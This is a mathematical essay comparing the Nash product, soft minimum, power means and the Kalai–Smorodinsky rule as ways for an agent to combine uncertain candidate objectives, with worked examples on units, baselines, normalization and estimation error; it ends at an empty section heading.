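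The exponential average has the advantage of approaching the true extreme faster than mellowmax as the sharpness increases. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports this for the maximum. At β = 0.1 and gains of (50, 5,000), A is 50.0 and the 1/n version of the soft minimum is 56.9. The difference matters for a learning algorithm that needs an accurate value, but an agent that only ranks outcomes can ignore it, because nearly all of the 6.9 points come from the constant (log n)/β, which is the same for every outcome.

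## In what sense the Nash product is a soft minimum

In the running example, a soft minimum with β ≈ 0.00093 gives the same even split as the Nash product. Doubling the budget would halve the matching β, so this value matches only for this budget. The two formulas do have an exact connection, but it uses the logarithms of the gains.

### Power means

Take the 1/n version of the soft minimum and put in log g_i instead of g_i. Since exp(−β log g_i) equals g_i^(−β), the result is

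−(1/β) log((1/n) Σ g_i^(−β)).

Exponentiating this (a derivation) gives

((1/n) Σ g_i^(−β))^(−1/β),

which is a *power mean* with exponent −β. To compute the power mean with exponent p, raise each gain to the power p, take the average, and raise the average to the power 1/p. An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As the exponent goes to minus infinity, the power mean approaches the minimum. The formula breaks down at exponent 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, N^(1/n), which ranks outcomes exactly as the Nash product does.

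The limit at 0 is the geometric mean because, as β approaches zero, the 1/n version of the soft minimum approaches the arithmetic mean of its inputs, and the arithmetic mean of the log gains is the log of their geometric mean. On the log scale, then, the Nash product is a soft minimum with zero sharpness. Any positive β gives a rule closer to the minimum. The plain sum has exponent 1, so β = −1, and a negative β turns the soft minimum into a soft maximum.

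Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the power-mean family to score policies for an agent with a separate reward for each user. In their opening example, a delivery company's agent maximizes completed deliveries, and service gets worse at some locations. They focus on the geometric mean as a compromise between the sum and the minimum.

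In the running example, the best split under a power mean (a derivation) satisfies

x/y = 100^(β/(1+β)) for β > −1.

| Exponent | β | Units on welfare | Footage gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | −1 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.99 | 9,901 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 1 | 90.9 | 909 |
| −2 | 2 | 95.6 | 444 |
| −10 | 10 | 98.5 | 150 |
| −∞ (minimum) | ∞ | 99.01 | 99.01 |

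The score itself can also be far above the smallest gain, m. Exponentiating the bounds on the soft minimum shows that, for n candidates, a power mean with exponent −β lies between m and n^(1/β) · m (a derivation). With two candidates, the harmonic mean (β = 1) is therefore at most twice the smallest gain. As β approaches zero, n^(1/β) grows without limit, and the geometric mean has no such bound. If the agent spends 0.01 units on welfare and the rest on footage, the gains are 0.01 and 9,999. Their harmonic mean is 0.02 and their geometric mean is 10, a thousand times the smallest gain.

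Like the minimum, the geometric mean is zero whenever any gain is zero. The same is true of every power mean with a negative exponent, if we take the limit as the gain shrinks to zero. Power means with positive exponents lack this property. For example, with an exponent of 0.5, gains of 0 and 10,000 have a power mean of 2,500. The Nash product is therefore the rule in this family closest to the plain sum that still assigns zero to any outcome where a candidate gains nothing.

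Many more rules favour the worse-off in a weaker sense. Fan and colleagues discuss the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a score should rise when a better-off user transfers utility to a worse-off one, if the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Every power mean with an exponent below 1 satisfies this principle, and so does log-sum-exp, because its marginal weights are larger for lower gains. But the principle covers only one-for-one transfers. In the running example, gaining a point of welfare means giving up 100 points of footage, and an agent that uses an exponent of 0.5 satisfies the principle while devoting less than one unit in a hundred to welfare.

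### How the sharpness varies with the gain

The comparison so far puts the soft minimum on the log scale. On the original scale, both rules amount to adding up some function f of each gain. For the Nash product, f(g) = log g. For the soft minimum, f(g) = −exp(−βg), because the logarithm outside the sum doesn't affect the ranking. The slope f′(g) is the value of one more point, and

−f″(g)/f′(g)

is the proportional rate at which that value falls as the gain grows. Economists call this ratio absolute risk aversion when f is a person's utility for money.

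Differentiating log g gives a slope of 1/g and a second derivative of −1/g², so the size of the second derivative relative to the slope is 1/g. The same calculation for −exp(−βg) gives β at every gain. Near a gain of g, the Nash product therefore acts like a soft minimum with sharpness 1/g, which is 100 at a gain of 0.01 and 0.001 at a gain of 1,000.

The next table shows how many times as much a point counts for the lower candidate as for the higher one.

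| Gains | Nash product | Soft minimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.06 | 6 | 1.005 |
| 1 and 6 | 6 | 1.65 |
| 10 and 60 | 6 | 148 |
| 1,000 and 1,050 | 1.05 | 148 |

The Nash product and the soft minimum have the same local sharpness at a gain of 10, which is 1/β. The product is sharper than the soft minimum at smaller gains and less sharp at larger ones. When all the gains are in the thousands, the product clearly does not behave like a minimum.

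The difference can change which outcome is chosen. Suppose an agent can produce gains of (80, 80) or (120, 70), or choose between them by lottery. The minimum is higher for the first, and so is a soft minimum with β = 0.1, at 73.1 against 69.9. The Nash product is higher for the second, at 8,400 against 6,400, because moving from the first to the second raises one candidate's gain by 50% and lowers the other's by only 12.5%. No lottery between the two gives a higher product. The plain sum is also higher for the second.

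This also explains the figure of 0.00093. At the even split, the two candidates' gains are 50 and 5,000, and the product's local sharpness falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 between them. Its average over that interval is log(5,000/50)/(5,000 − 50), or about 0.00093. A soft minimum with that constant sharpness gives the two candidates the same relative weights as the product does (a derivation).

Other power means have a local sharpness of (1 + β)/g. A larger β increases the sharpness at every gain, but the sharpness still falls as the gain grows, so no power mean reproduces log-sum-exp on the original gains.

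### Two kinds of worst case

A minimum is what is left after an opponent has done their worst. Imagine that the agent chooses an outcome, and an opponent then chooses probabilities q_i for the candidates so as to make the average gain as low as possible. An unrestricted opponent would put all the probability on the lowest gain, which produces the hard minimum. The soft minimum corresponds to an opponent who must pay for concentrating the probability:

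S = the least value, over probability weights q, of Σ q_i g_i + (1/β) Σ q_i log q_i.

The second term is −(log n)/β when the opponent spreads the probability evenly, and it rises to 0 when the opponent puts it all on one candidate. As β grows, this increase shrinks, and the opponent can pick the worst candidate.

The proof is short (a derivation). The marginal weights π_i of the soft minimum satisfy log π_i = β(S − g_i), so g_i = S − (1/β) log π_i. Substituting this gives

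Σ q_i g_i + (1/β) Σ q_i log q_i = S + (1/β) Σ q_i log(q_i/π_i).

The last sum is the relative entropy of q with respect to π, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals π. The opponent's best choice is therefore π, the marginal weights. At gains of 98.6 and 145 with β = 0.1, the opponent puts probability 100/101 on welfare.

The geometric mean corresponds to an opponent who leaves the probabilities alone and sets the exchange rates between candidates. This opponent multiplies each gain by a positive rate λ_i before averaging, and the rates must have a product of 1:

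N^(1/n) = the least value, over such rates λ, of (1/n) Σ λ_i g_i.

This follows from the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. For any allowed rates,

(1/n) Σ λ_i g_i ≥ (λ_1 g_1 · … · λ_n g_n)^(1/n) = N^(1/n),

and the two sides are equal exactly when all the λ_i g_i are equal, so the worst rates are λ_i = N^(1/n)/g_i (a derivation, for positive gains). When welfare has a gain of 50 and footage 5,000, the geometric mean is 500. The opponent sets the rates at 10 and 0.1, and each candidate then counts for 500. If a gain is zero, the opponent can push the average as close to zero as they like by raising that candidate's rate without limit and lowering the others.

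Fixing the product of the rates at 1 serves only to stop the opponent from shrinking every rate at once. A different fixed product would multiply all the scores by the same constant, so the ranking would not change.

The soft minimum therefore protects an agent whose designers may be wrong about which candidate is right, while the product protects against mistakes about how many points of footage are worth a point of welfare. The designers in the happy-humans story know neither, but they wanted a conservative mix because they didn't know which candidate was right. The opponent behind the product never singles out one candidate, since the worst choice of rates makes every candidate contribute the same amount, so the product's protection is at best an indirect argument for using it to hedge against a wrong objective.

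### Units in which the sum and the minimum agree

Now suppose that the exchange rates stay fixed at the opponent's worst choice for the Nash optimum. Would the agent then want to move to a different outcome? Not if the feasible set is convex. The reason is the proportional-fairness inequality that gave each candidate its guaranteed share of 1/n. With g* for the gains at the largest Nash product, all positive, every feasible g satisfies

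Σ g_i/g_i* ≤ n.

Scott Garrabrant used the reasoning behind this inequality to relate the Nash product to both the sum and the minimum. Dividing each candidate's gain by its value at the Nash optimum makes every rescaled gain 1 there, so the rescaled gains sum to n. By the inequality, no feasible outcome has a larger sum, so the average rescaled gain is never above 1. The smallest gain can't exceed the average, so no feasible outcome has a larger minimum either. In these units, the Nash optimum maximizes both the sum and the minimum.

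The Nash solution also maximizes the soft minimum in the new units, for every β (a derivation). The 1/n version of the soft minimum never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the gains, which is at most 1 in these units, and it equals 1 when all the gains are 1. The same argument applies to every power mean with an exponent of 1 or less. On a convex feasible set, the Nash product and the soft minimum can therefore have different maximizers only because of the units in which the gains are measured.

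In the running example, the optimum is (50, 5,000), so the rescaled gains are x/50 and 100y/5,000, or y/50. Their sum is (x + y)/50, which equals 2 for every way of spending the full budget. The even split maximizes the sum, but so does spending everything on footage. The minimum, by contrast, is maximized only by the even split. With diminishing returns to both kinds of spending, the sum would have a unique maximum there too.

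*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train a single policy on comparisons made by groups of people who disagree. In its example, the first group gives options A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. The sum is 1 for all three options, while the product and the minimum are both largest at the compromise, B. This agreement depends on the two groups' rewards already being on the same scale. If we multiplied the second group's rewards by ten and allowed lotteries, the product would still be largest at B's rewards, now (0.5, 5), but the minimum would be largest for a lottery that mostly picks A and gives each group an expected reward of about 0.91 (also a derivation).

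Convexity also matters. If the only outcomes are (10, 10) and (1, 50) and the agent can't use lotteries, the first has the larger product, 100 against 50. But in the rescaled units the second outcome is (0.1, 5), and its sum of 5.1 is well above the first outcome's sum of 2.

Garrabrant presents the result as a way to choose between two moral rules for someone who does not know which person they will turn out to be. Maximizing the average requires a probability of being each person and a scale for each person's utility, while maximizing the minimum requires a scale and a zero point for each person. Garrabrant sees some hope of settling the probabilities and zero points, but much less of finding the scales directly. The Nash product needs only the probabilities and zero points.

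If the utilities are badly scaled, maximizing either the sum or the minimum can give one party nearly everything. In Garrabrant's example, Cookie Monster gets so much utility from each cookie that maximizing the sum gives him nearly all the resources. Oscar the Grouch hates everything and can gain only a minuscule amount of utility, so maximizing the minimum devotes nearly all the resources to him. In the running example, footage corresponds to Cookie Monster, and welfare corresponds to Oscar under the hard minimum, where it gets 99 of the 100 units.

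### Is the Nash outcome the only one?

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld asked whether Garrabrant had shown that no other outcome has this property. Garrabrant's proof showed only that a suitable rescaling exists for the Nash optimum. Garrabrant corrected the original claim that the outcome was almost unique, which need not hold with three or more candidates.

Garrabrant's counterexample has gains a, b and c, where a can be at most 1 and b² + c² can be at most 1. The Nash optimum is a = 1 with b = c ≈ 0.71. Multiplying the three gains by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 turns the outcome (1, 0.6, 0.8) into rescaled gains of 0.1, 0.36 and 0.64 (these numbers are a derivation). Their sum, 1.1, is the highest possible. Their minimum, 0.1, is also the highest possible, because the first candidate's rescaled gain can never exceed 0.1. This outcome therefore maximizes both the sum and the minimum of the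 rescaled gains, but its product in the original units is 0.48, compared with 0.5 at the Nash optimum.

The trick makes one candidate's scale so small that it always determines the minimum, which leaves the other two unprotected. Garrabrant notes that this cannot happen with two candidates. With more, we can prevent it by also requiring all the rescaled gains to be equal. Suppose they all equal 1 at an outcome that maximizes their sum. Then the rescaled gains at every feasible outcome average at most 1, and their geometric mean can't be higher than their average. The outcome where they all equal 1 therefore maximizes the product. On a convex set, only one combination of gains does that, though several policies may produce it.

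The older literature already included the stronger requirement. In *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions*, Salamanca Lugo defines the egalitarian condition for two bargainers as equal weighted gains, λ_1 g_1 = λ_2 g_2. The Nash solution is the only efficient outcome for which the same weights can both satisfy this condition and make the outcome maximize the weighted sum of gains. Salamanca Lugo traces this theorem to a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi and a 1991 textbook by Roger Myerson.

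Shapley's *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967) applied the same idea to games in general. An outcome can be the value of a game only if some scaling factors make it both equitable and efficient (maximizing the total payoff). Rachmilevitch's *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023) credits the 1969 version of Shapley's paper with proving uniqueness among solutions that do not depend on the scale of anyone's utility. Menahem Yaari's *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash* (1981) later brought Shapley and Nash into a discussion of distributive justice.

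All these versions are limited because one must already know the Nash optimum to find the scaling factors. Salamanca Lugo makes this point by contrasting weights that come from outside the problem with the Nash solution's weights, which the problem itself determines. Shapley saw nothing wrong with this, and *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), a reprint of the paper, describes comparisons between people's utilities as "a nonbasic, derivative concept". That is convenient for designers who have no idea how to compare welfare with footage. But if designers have good reason to think that one happy person is worth a thousand videos, the theorem gives them no reason to replace that figure with the one that makes the sum and the minimum agree.

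### Closer to the sum or to the minimum?

In the original units, the outcome that maximizes the product usually maximizes neither the sum nor the minimum. Rachmilevitch (2015), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, proves several versions of the claim that the Nash solution is a compromise between the two with a bias towards the sum. One such bias follows from the inequality above (a derivation). If the Nash optimum gives every candidate the same gain, dividing all gains by that amount doesn't change which outcome has the largest sum, so the optimum also maximizes the plain sum. However, an outcome can maximize both the product and the sum without maximizing the minimum. For example, (120, 70) has a higher product and sum than (80, 80) but a lower minimum.

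The 2023 paper's result is more mixed. Two people divide a pie of size 1. At the Nash solution, marginal utility divided by utility is the same for both. Rachmilevitch defines a midpoint between the sum's choice and the equal-gain choice, and proves that the Nash solution is on the sum's side of it when this common ratio is below 1 and on the other side when the ratio is above 1. But the ratio is a proportional increase per unit of pie, so it depends on the unit. Measuring the same pie as 100 units instead of 1 makes the ratio 100 times smaller and moves the midpoint, which can reverse the result (a derivation). This measure therefore seems unlikely to settle the question.

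With three candidates, the product's allocation need not lie between those of the sum and the minimum. Rachmilevitch gives a general counterexample, which the agent with 100 units can illustrate. Suppose a third candidate gains only 0.01 points per unit, so it can gain at most 1. The sum still gives everything to footage and leaves welfare with 0. The minimum spends 99 units on the third candidate, and all three gains are about 0.99. The product spends a third of the budget on each candidate, which gives welfare 33.3, far more than under either other rule.

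### Which sense each result supports

The Nash product is not a soft minimum if that term requires staying within a known distance of the smallest gain. The power-mean result rules out such a bound, but it supports describing the product as related to the minimum and zero whenever the minimum is zero. The curvature comparison supports the name "soft minimum" for a candidate close to its baseline, where the product is sharp enough for any purpose, but undermines it for candidates with large gains.

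The Nash product has a worst-case interpretation in which an opponent sets the exchange rates between the candidates' utilities, so the worst case is over units rather than candidates. Garrabrant's result supports the strongest sense of "soft minimum", in which the product and the minimum choose the same outcome, but it holds only on a convex feasible set and in units that nobody can know before finding the Nash optimum.

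## What happens when units or zero points change

Designers normally write each candidate objective in whatever units are convenient. They might count footage in hours or minutes, or score welfare out of 1 or 100. These choices carry no information about which objective is right, so ideally they wouldn't affect what the agent does.

### Why units drop out of the product

Suppose the designers replace one candidate u_k with a·u_k + b, where a is positive. If they also use the new function to value the baseline, b cancels and the gain becomes a·g_k. The weighted Nash product becomes (a derivation)

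g_1^(w_1) · … · (a·g_k)^(w_k) · … · g_n^(w_n) = a^(w_k) · N_w.

This multiplies every outcome's score by the same positive number, so the ranking of outcomes and the choice stay the same. The designers can repeat the step for each candidate, using a different a and b.

Kıbrıs checks this on the tariff negotiation. Doubling the European Union's utility doubles its gain but leaves the tariff at 1/2. Only straight-line changes leave the outcome the same, as the square root in the same example showed. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes an algorithm whose outcome stays the same even under curved changes. Its mediator knows only the direction in which each agent would most like to move.

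Some philosophers value this invariance when dealing with moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral theory is right and each theory serves as a candidate objective. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor who is nearly certain that a malaria charity is the best cause but has a tiny credence (degree of belief) in a religion that values saving a soul astronomically more than saving a life. If the religion's values are large enough, it determines which option has the highest probability-weighted sum. In another of their cases, multiplying one theory's values by ten doesn't change the Nash choice. They count this resistance to "fanaticism" as an advantage.

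### Nash's axioms

A bargaining rule takes a feasible set and a baseline and selects one outcome. Nash's theorem concerns rules that satisfy four axioms:

1. *Scale invariance*: changing the unit or the zero of anyone's utility does not change the selected outcome.
2. *Pareto optimality*: no feasible alternative is better for one party and at least as good for all the others.
3. *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, they get equal gains.
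4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the rule did not select, while the baseline stays put, does not change the selection.

If the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, and everybody can gain something, maximizing the Nash product is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. *The Bargaining Problem* numbers only three of them. Nash built the fourth, scale invariance, into the set-up by allowing each utility function to be multiplied by any positive number.

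For the proof, we can choose units in which every gain at the Nash optimum is 1. By the inequality behind the guaranteed shares, the gains of any feasible outcome then add up to at most n, so the feasible set fits inside a larger, symmetric set with the same limit. In the larger set, any rule that satisfies the axioms must select the outcome where every gain is 1, by symmetry and Pareto optimality. That outcome is also in the original set, so by the fourth axiom the rule must select it there too. By scale invariance, the rule therefore selects the Nash optimum in the original units as well.

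Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Nash's theorem still holds when individual rationality replaces Pareto optimality. Everyone must end up strictly above the baseline, because a rule that always stayed at the baseline would satisfy the other three axioms. Kıbrıs notes that without symmetry, the remaining axioms allow the weighted products. An agent that considers one candidate likelier than another has good reason to drop symmetry, but the other axioms don't determine the weights.

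### The same resources in different units

The soft minimum fails the first axiom. In the running example, let a unit of resources buy a points of welfare or c points of footage. At the best split, the marginal weights satisfy a·π_1 = c·π_2, which gives (a derivation)

g_2 − g_1 = log(c/a)/β.

With a = 1, c = 100 and β = 0.1, welfare gets 98.6 units. If the designers instead count footage in points a thousand times larger, one unit of resources produces 0.1 points, and the required difference g_2 − g_1 becomes log(0.1)/0.1, or about −23.03. Substituting g_1 = x and g_2 = 0.1(100 − x) gives 10 − 1.1x = −23.03, so x ≈ 30.0. Welfare's share falls from 98.6 units to about 30, even though the agent can still produce the same people and videos.

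The table shows how many of the 100 units go to welfare under each rule, with β = 0.1 for the soft minimum. All values are derived.

| Welfare points per unit | Footage points per unit | Sum | Soft minimum | Hard minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | any split | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 30.0 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 46.6 | 1.0 | 50 |
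| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 50 |

The last two rows have the same ratio between welfare and footage points, and the hard minimum gives the same split in both. The soft minimum gives different splits, because multiplying every gain by 100 has the same effect as multiplying β by 100. Designers who use the soft minimum therefore have to correctly set both the exchange rate between the candidates and the size of a point relative to 1/β.

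A change of units can turn one of Garrabrant's monsters into the other. Footage is Cookie Monster in the first row but Oscar the Grouch in the last, because there it can gain at most 100 points while welfare can gain 10,000, so the hard minimum gives it 99 units. Units can also make either monster arbitrarily powerful. At a million points of footage per unit, the hard minimum would leave footage about a ten-thousandth of a unit of resources. When all the gains are small, the soft minimum behaves more like the sum, which makes Oscar somewhat weaker but makes Cookie Monster a problem again.

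### What the product cannot see

Ignoring the size of the numbers is a mistake if the size means something. In the online essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* and its discussion, Alice and Bob must split 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can only split the tokens, the Nash product gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. Both would do better if Bob bought Alice's tokens for a dollar. Once the feasible set includes payments, the product selects a deal in which Bob takes all the tokens, exchanges them for $1 billion, and pays Alice half.

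Without payments, maximizing the product gives the same result whether Bob cares a billion times as much as Alice or just writes his utility in bigger numbers. When payments are possible, Bob's willingness to pay distinguishes the two cases.

Nash's paper includes a version with money, in which the parties make the exchange with the largest total gain and split the profit equally. If we apply this to Bill and Jack and assume a point is worth the same amount of money to each (a derivation), Bill keeps the ball because he values it more than Jack does. The exchange gives Bill 14 points and Jack 4, and Bill pays Jack 5 points' worth of money, so each gains 9. Without money, Jack got the ball, and the gains were 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack.

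One commenter objected that splitting the billion equally puts no value on Bob's ability to get a better price. The author replied that the money exists only if both parties agree, so their positions are symmetric. Neither disputed that the 50–50 token split is inefficient.

Candidate objectives have no money, so information about stakes has to come from the designers. Suppose the designers know that spending on welfare saves lives if welfare is the right objective, while spending on footage only makes an archive slightly larger if footage is the right objective. The unweighted product still splits the resources evenly. The designers could raise the weight on welfare, but then the weights would no longer be probabilities, and someone would still have to decide how much footage a life is worth.

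Some information about stakes survives, because the product can compare how much different decisions matter within one candidate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. She divides her credence equally between two theories. On the first, killing the one person is better, but it matters far more that the money goes to extinction risk. On the second, giving to homeless people is slightly better, but it matters far more that she does not kill. Under the Nash rule, she should flip a coin for each choice if she treats them separately. If she treats them as one package, she should let the two die and fund the work on extinction risk, which follows each theory on the choice that matters most under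 it.

With each theory's worst result as its baseline, the package in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example gives each theory a gain of 19 out of a possible 20, while the two coin flips give each an average gain of 10 (derived from their numbers). The rule's advice therefore depends on which decisions someone bundles together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a real problem, since nobody can put every decision of a lifetime into one calculation.

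### Where the baseline comes from

Moving a candidate's baseline changes the result unless its utilities shift by the same amount. Suppose two parties split 10 points and get nothing if they disagree. If the first party gets t points, the product of their gains is t(10 − t), which is largest at (5, 5). If the first party would get 4 points even without a deal, the product becomes (t − 4)(10 − t), and the best split is (7, 3). In both cases, each party gets its baseline plus half of the points left after both baselines are subtracted. This makes sense in a negotiation, where a party with a good fallback can hold out for more, but a candidate objective's fallback is whatever its designers choose.

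In the running example, suppose the designers use an existing policy as the baseline, and it spends 20 units on welfare and nothing on footage. The product is then largest at 60 units for welfare instead of 50. The soft minimum with β = 0.1 is largest at 98.8 units for welfare instead of 98.6 (both derivations). In these units, the soft minimum is less sensitive than the product to the baseline, though far more sensitive to the units.

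Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss this difficulty at length. Moral theories bargain only in a metaphorical sense, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They consider several baselines:

- the *anti-utopia point*, which assigns every theory its own worst available result at once;
- the *random dictator point*, where a lottery weighted by credence picks one theory, which then gets its favourite option;
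- a baseline from outside the problem, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best apart from morality.

They find no baseline uniquely compelling. If the baseline depends on the available options, irrelevant alternatives can also affect the choice. In one example, Abdullah chooses between grants for cash transfers, vegan leaflets and disease eradication. These are worth 10, 20 and 15 under a theory that counts all sentient creatures, and 10, 0 and 9 under a theory that counts only humans. From the anti-utopia point of (10, 0), disease eradication has the largest product of gains, 5 × 9 = 45.

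Then a fourth application proposes injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals, which is worth −50 on one theory and 0 on the other. Abdullah would never fund it, but it lowers the anti-utopia point to (−50, 0). The product is now 600 for cash transfers and 585 for disease eradication, so the choice switches to cash transfers (derived here, assuming equal credences). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that taking the worst results only among Pareto-optimal options, which excludes the rat study, can avoid this kind of shift.

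Kaczmarek and colleagues use another baseline, in which the budget is divided among the theories in proportion to the person's credence in each, and each share is spent as its theory recommends. In one of their cases, a donor has equal credence in a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Giving the whole budget to a fertility charity is worth 10 according to the first theory and −10 according to the second, and a contraception charity is worth the reverse. Malaria nets are worth 3 according to both. The baseline splits the budget equally between the fertility and contraception charities, whose effects cancel out, giving (0, 0). Maximising the product from there puts the whole budget into nets.

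With 80% credence in the first theory, the split between nets and fertility depends on the method. The baseline of Kaczmarek and colleagues gives 44% to nets and the rest to fertility. If credences are used as exponents instead, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose, nets get 36% when gains are measured from the random dictator point and 57% when they are measured from the anti-utopia point (all derivations). Each method is defensible, and Nash's axioms don't determine which one to use.

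A baseline can undo the resistance to fanaticism. Suppose welfare has a weight of 99%, but the designers set its baseline at −10,000 points, as though the alternative were a disaster. Spending nothing on welfare now lowers its gain from 10,100 to 10,000, a loss of about 1%. Maximizing the product therefore puts all 100 units into footage (a derivation). Welfare still gets its guaranteed 99% of its maximum gain, but all of that gain comes from avoiding the disaster. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the general condition for two options: an unlikely theory can determine the choice when the baseline is far worse than either option according to the likely theory, but only slightly worse according to the unlikely one.

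### Putting the candidates on a common scale first

The Nash product doesn't require candidates to have standardized units, but designers who prefer a sum or a soft minimum can try to standardize them before combining the candidates. *Range normalization* rescales each candidate so that its worst available outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. *Variance normalization* rescales the candidates so that they all have the same variance across the options. Both methods remove the original units, because multiplying a candidate by a positive constant multiplies its range and standard deviation by the same constant.

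In the running example, range normalization turns the gains into x/100 and y/100, and the soft minimum then splits the budget evenly. The designers still have to choose a new β, because at β = 0.1 the error can reach 6.9 points, which makes the formula useless on a scale that ends at 1.

Range normalization depends only on a theory's highest and lowest values. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* illustrates the danger with Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. She can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. Since the absolutist theory puts nearly every act at the top or bottom of its scale, range normalization makes the lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony. Under this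 normalization, Sophie should tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

The paper tentatively supports variance normalization, on the principle that equally credible theories should have equal influence. It also recommends taking the variance over all the decisions a person might face, because normalizing each decision separately can produce cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. However, hardly anyone could calculate this variance.

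Armstrong worked on this problem with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, and came to a different view. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he notes that adding an exact copy of an option changes variance normalization. For example, let two equally likely candidates value options A, B and C at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 1). After variance normalization, B has the highest total, 2.22 against 2.12 for A. If B is listed twice, A wins by 2.31 to 2.10 (a derivation). Irrelevant distinctions, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, can have a similar effect. Range normalization avoids both problems, and Armstrong found that it had the best formal properties of the methods he compared. However, he saw no good reason why the worst possible outcome should matter so much.

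### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

If the designers measure each range from the baseline and then maximize the hard minimum, they arrive at a well-known alternative to the Nash solution. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also singles out one rule for two parties. The rule selects the best feasible outcome at which both candidates get the same fraction of their maximum gain M_i (again counting only outcomes that leave nobody below the baseline):

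g_1/M_1 = g_2/M_2.

This outcome maximizes the smaller of the two fractions, which can be derived as follows. Suppose candidate 1 had the larger fraction at the maximum. Mixing in a small enough chance of candidate 2's best outcome would raise candidate 2's fraction while keeping candidate 1's fraction larger. This would raise the minimum above its maximum, which is impossible, so the fractions must be equal. The argument requires a convex feasible set.

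Like the Nash product, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not depend on units, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the running example, both rules split the budget evenly. Now suppose storage runs out after 60 units' worth of footage, so footage can gain at most 6,000 points. The even split is still possible, and the Nash product still selects it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires x/100 = y/60 and moves to 62.5 units for welfare and 37.5 for footage (a derivation), although neither plan reaches the storage limit.

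In return, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies a *monotonicity* axiom, under which a party should not lose when its options improve. The Nash product can violate this axiom. Suppose an agent can produce gains of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or any lottery among them. Both rules select (75, 75). If (100, 70) also becomes possible, then for any given gain to candidate 1, candidate 2 can get at least as much as before. But the Nash product now selects (100, 70), so candidate 2 loses 5 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects about (76.9, 76.9) (a derivation).

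When people bargain, it may be reasonable for the outcome to depend on the best result each party could have hoped for. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Luce and Raiffa's suggestion that a change in this maximum changes a party's "levels of aspiration", and they think the point has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. This dependence is less attractive when the candidate objectives may be proxies. The maximum for footage comes from an agent that spends everything on videos, and designers have little reason to trust their estimate of what that extreme outcome is worth.

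## Very small, zero and negative gains

After choosing a baseline, designers still have to estimate how much each option raises or lowers each candidate objective relative to it. An error that hardly matters when a gain is large can dominate the Nash product when the gain is close to zero. The formula needs extra rules when a gain is zero or negative.

### What counts as small

Because units are arbitrary, a gain of 0.1 points is neither large nor small in itself. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) points out that a change of units preserves the ratios between one candidate's gains. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) gives a short proof that it also preserves the sign of a gain.

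A gain is small when g_i/M_i, its ratio to the most the candidate could gain, is close to zero. By this measure, a gain of 100 points of footage is as small as a gain of 1 point of welfare, since each is 1% of its maximum.

With two equally weighted candidates, the share that the product guarantees keeps either gain from being small, but with 1,000 candidates it guarantees a welfare gain of only 0.1 points.

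### Errors near the baseline

Suppose the agent estimates this gain of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05. The slope of log g is 1/g, or 10 at this point, so an error of 0.05 changes the logarithm by about 0.5. At a gain of 50, the same error changes it by 0.001. More exactly, at a gain of 0.1, an estimate one standard error too high raises the logarithm by 0.41, and an estimate one standard error too low lowers it by 0.69. An estimate two standard errors too low is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity (all derivations).

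Such errors can easily reverse a choice. Suppose two plans both raise welfare by 0.1 points, and the second plan's gain in footage is 40% larger than the first's. If the agent overestimates the first plan's welfare gain by one standard error, as 0.15 points, that gain looks 50% larger than the second plan's, and the agent chooses the first plan. Changing the units doesn't help, because it multiplies the gain and its error by the same number.

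The soft minimum does not magnify such errors, because its marginal weights never exceed 1. For the same reason, it barely distinguishes a small gain from none, since raising welfare from 0 to 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the score. This tolerance of noise also depends on the units. If welfare points were a thousand times smaller, the error would be 50 points, which at β = 0.1 is enough to change the ratio of two marginal weights by a factor of 148.

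### Learning without a slope bound

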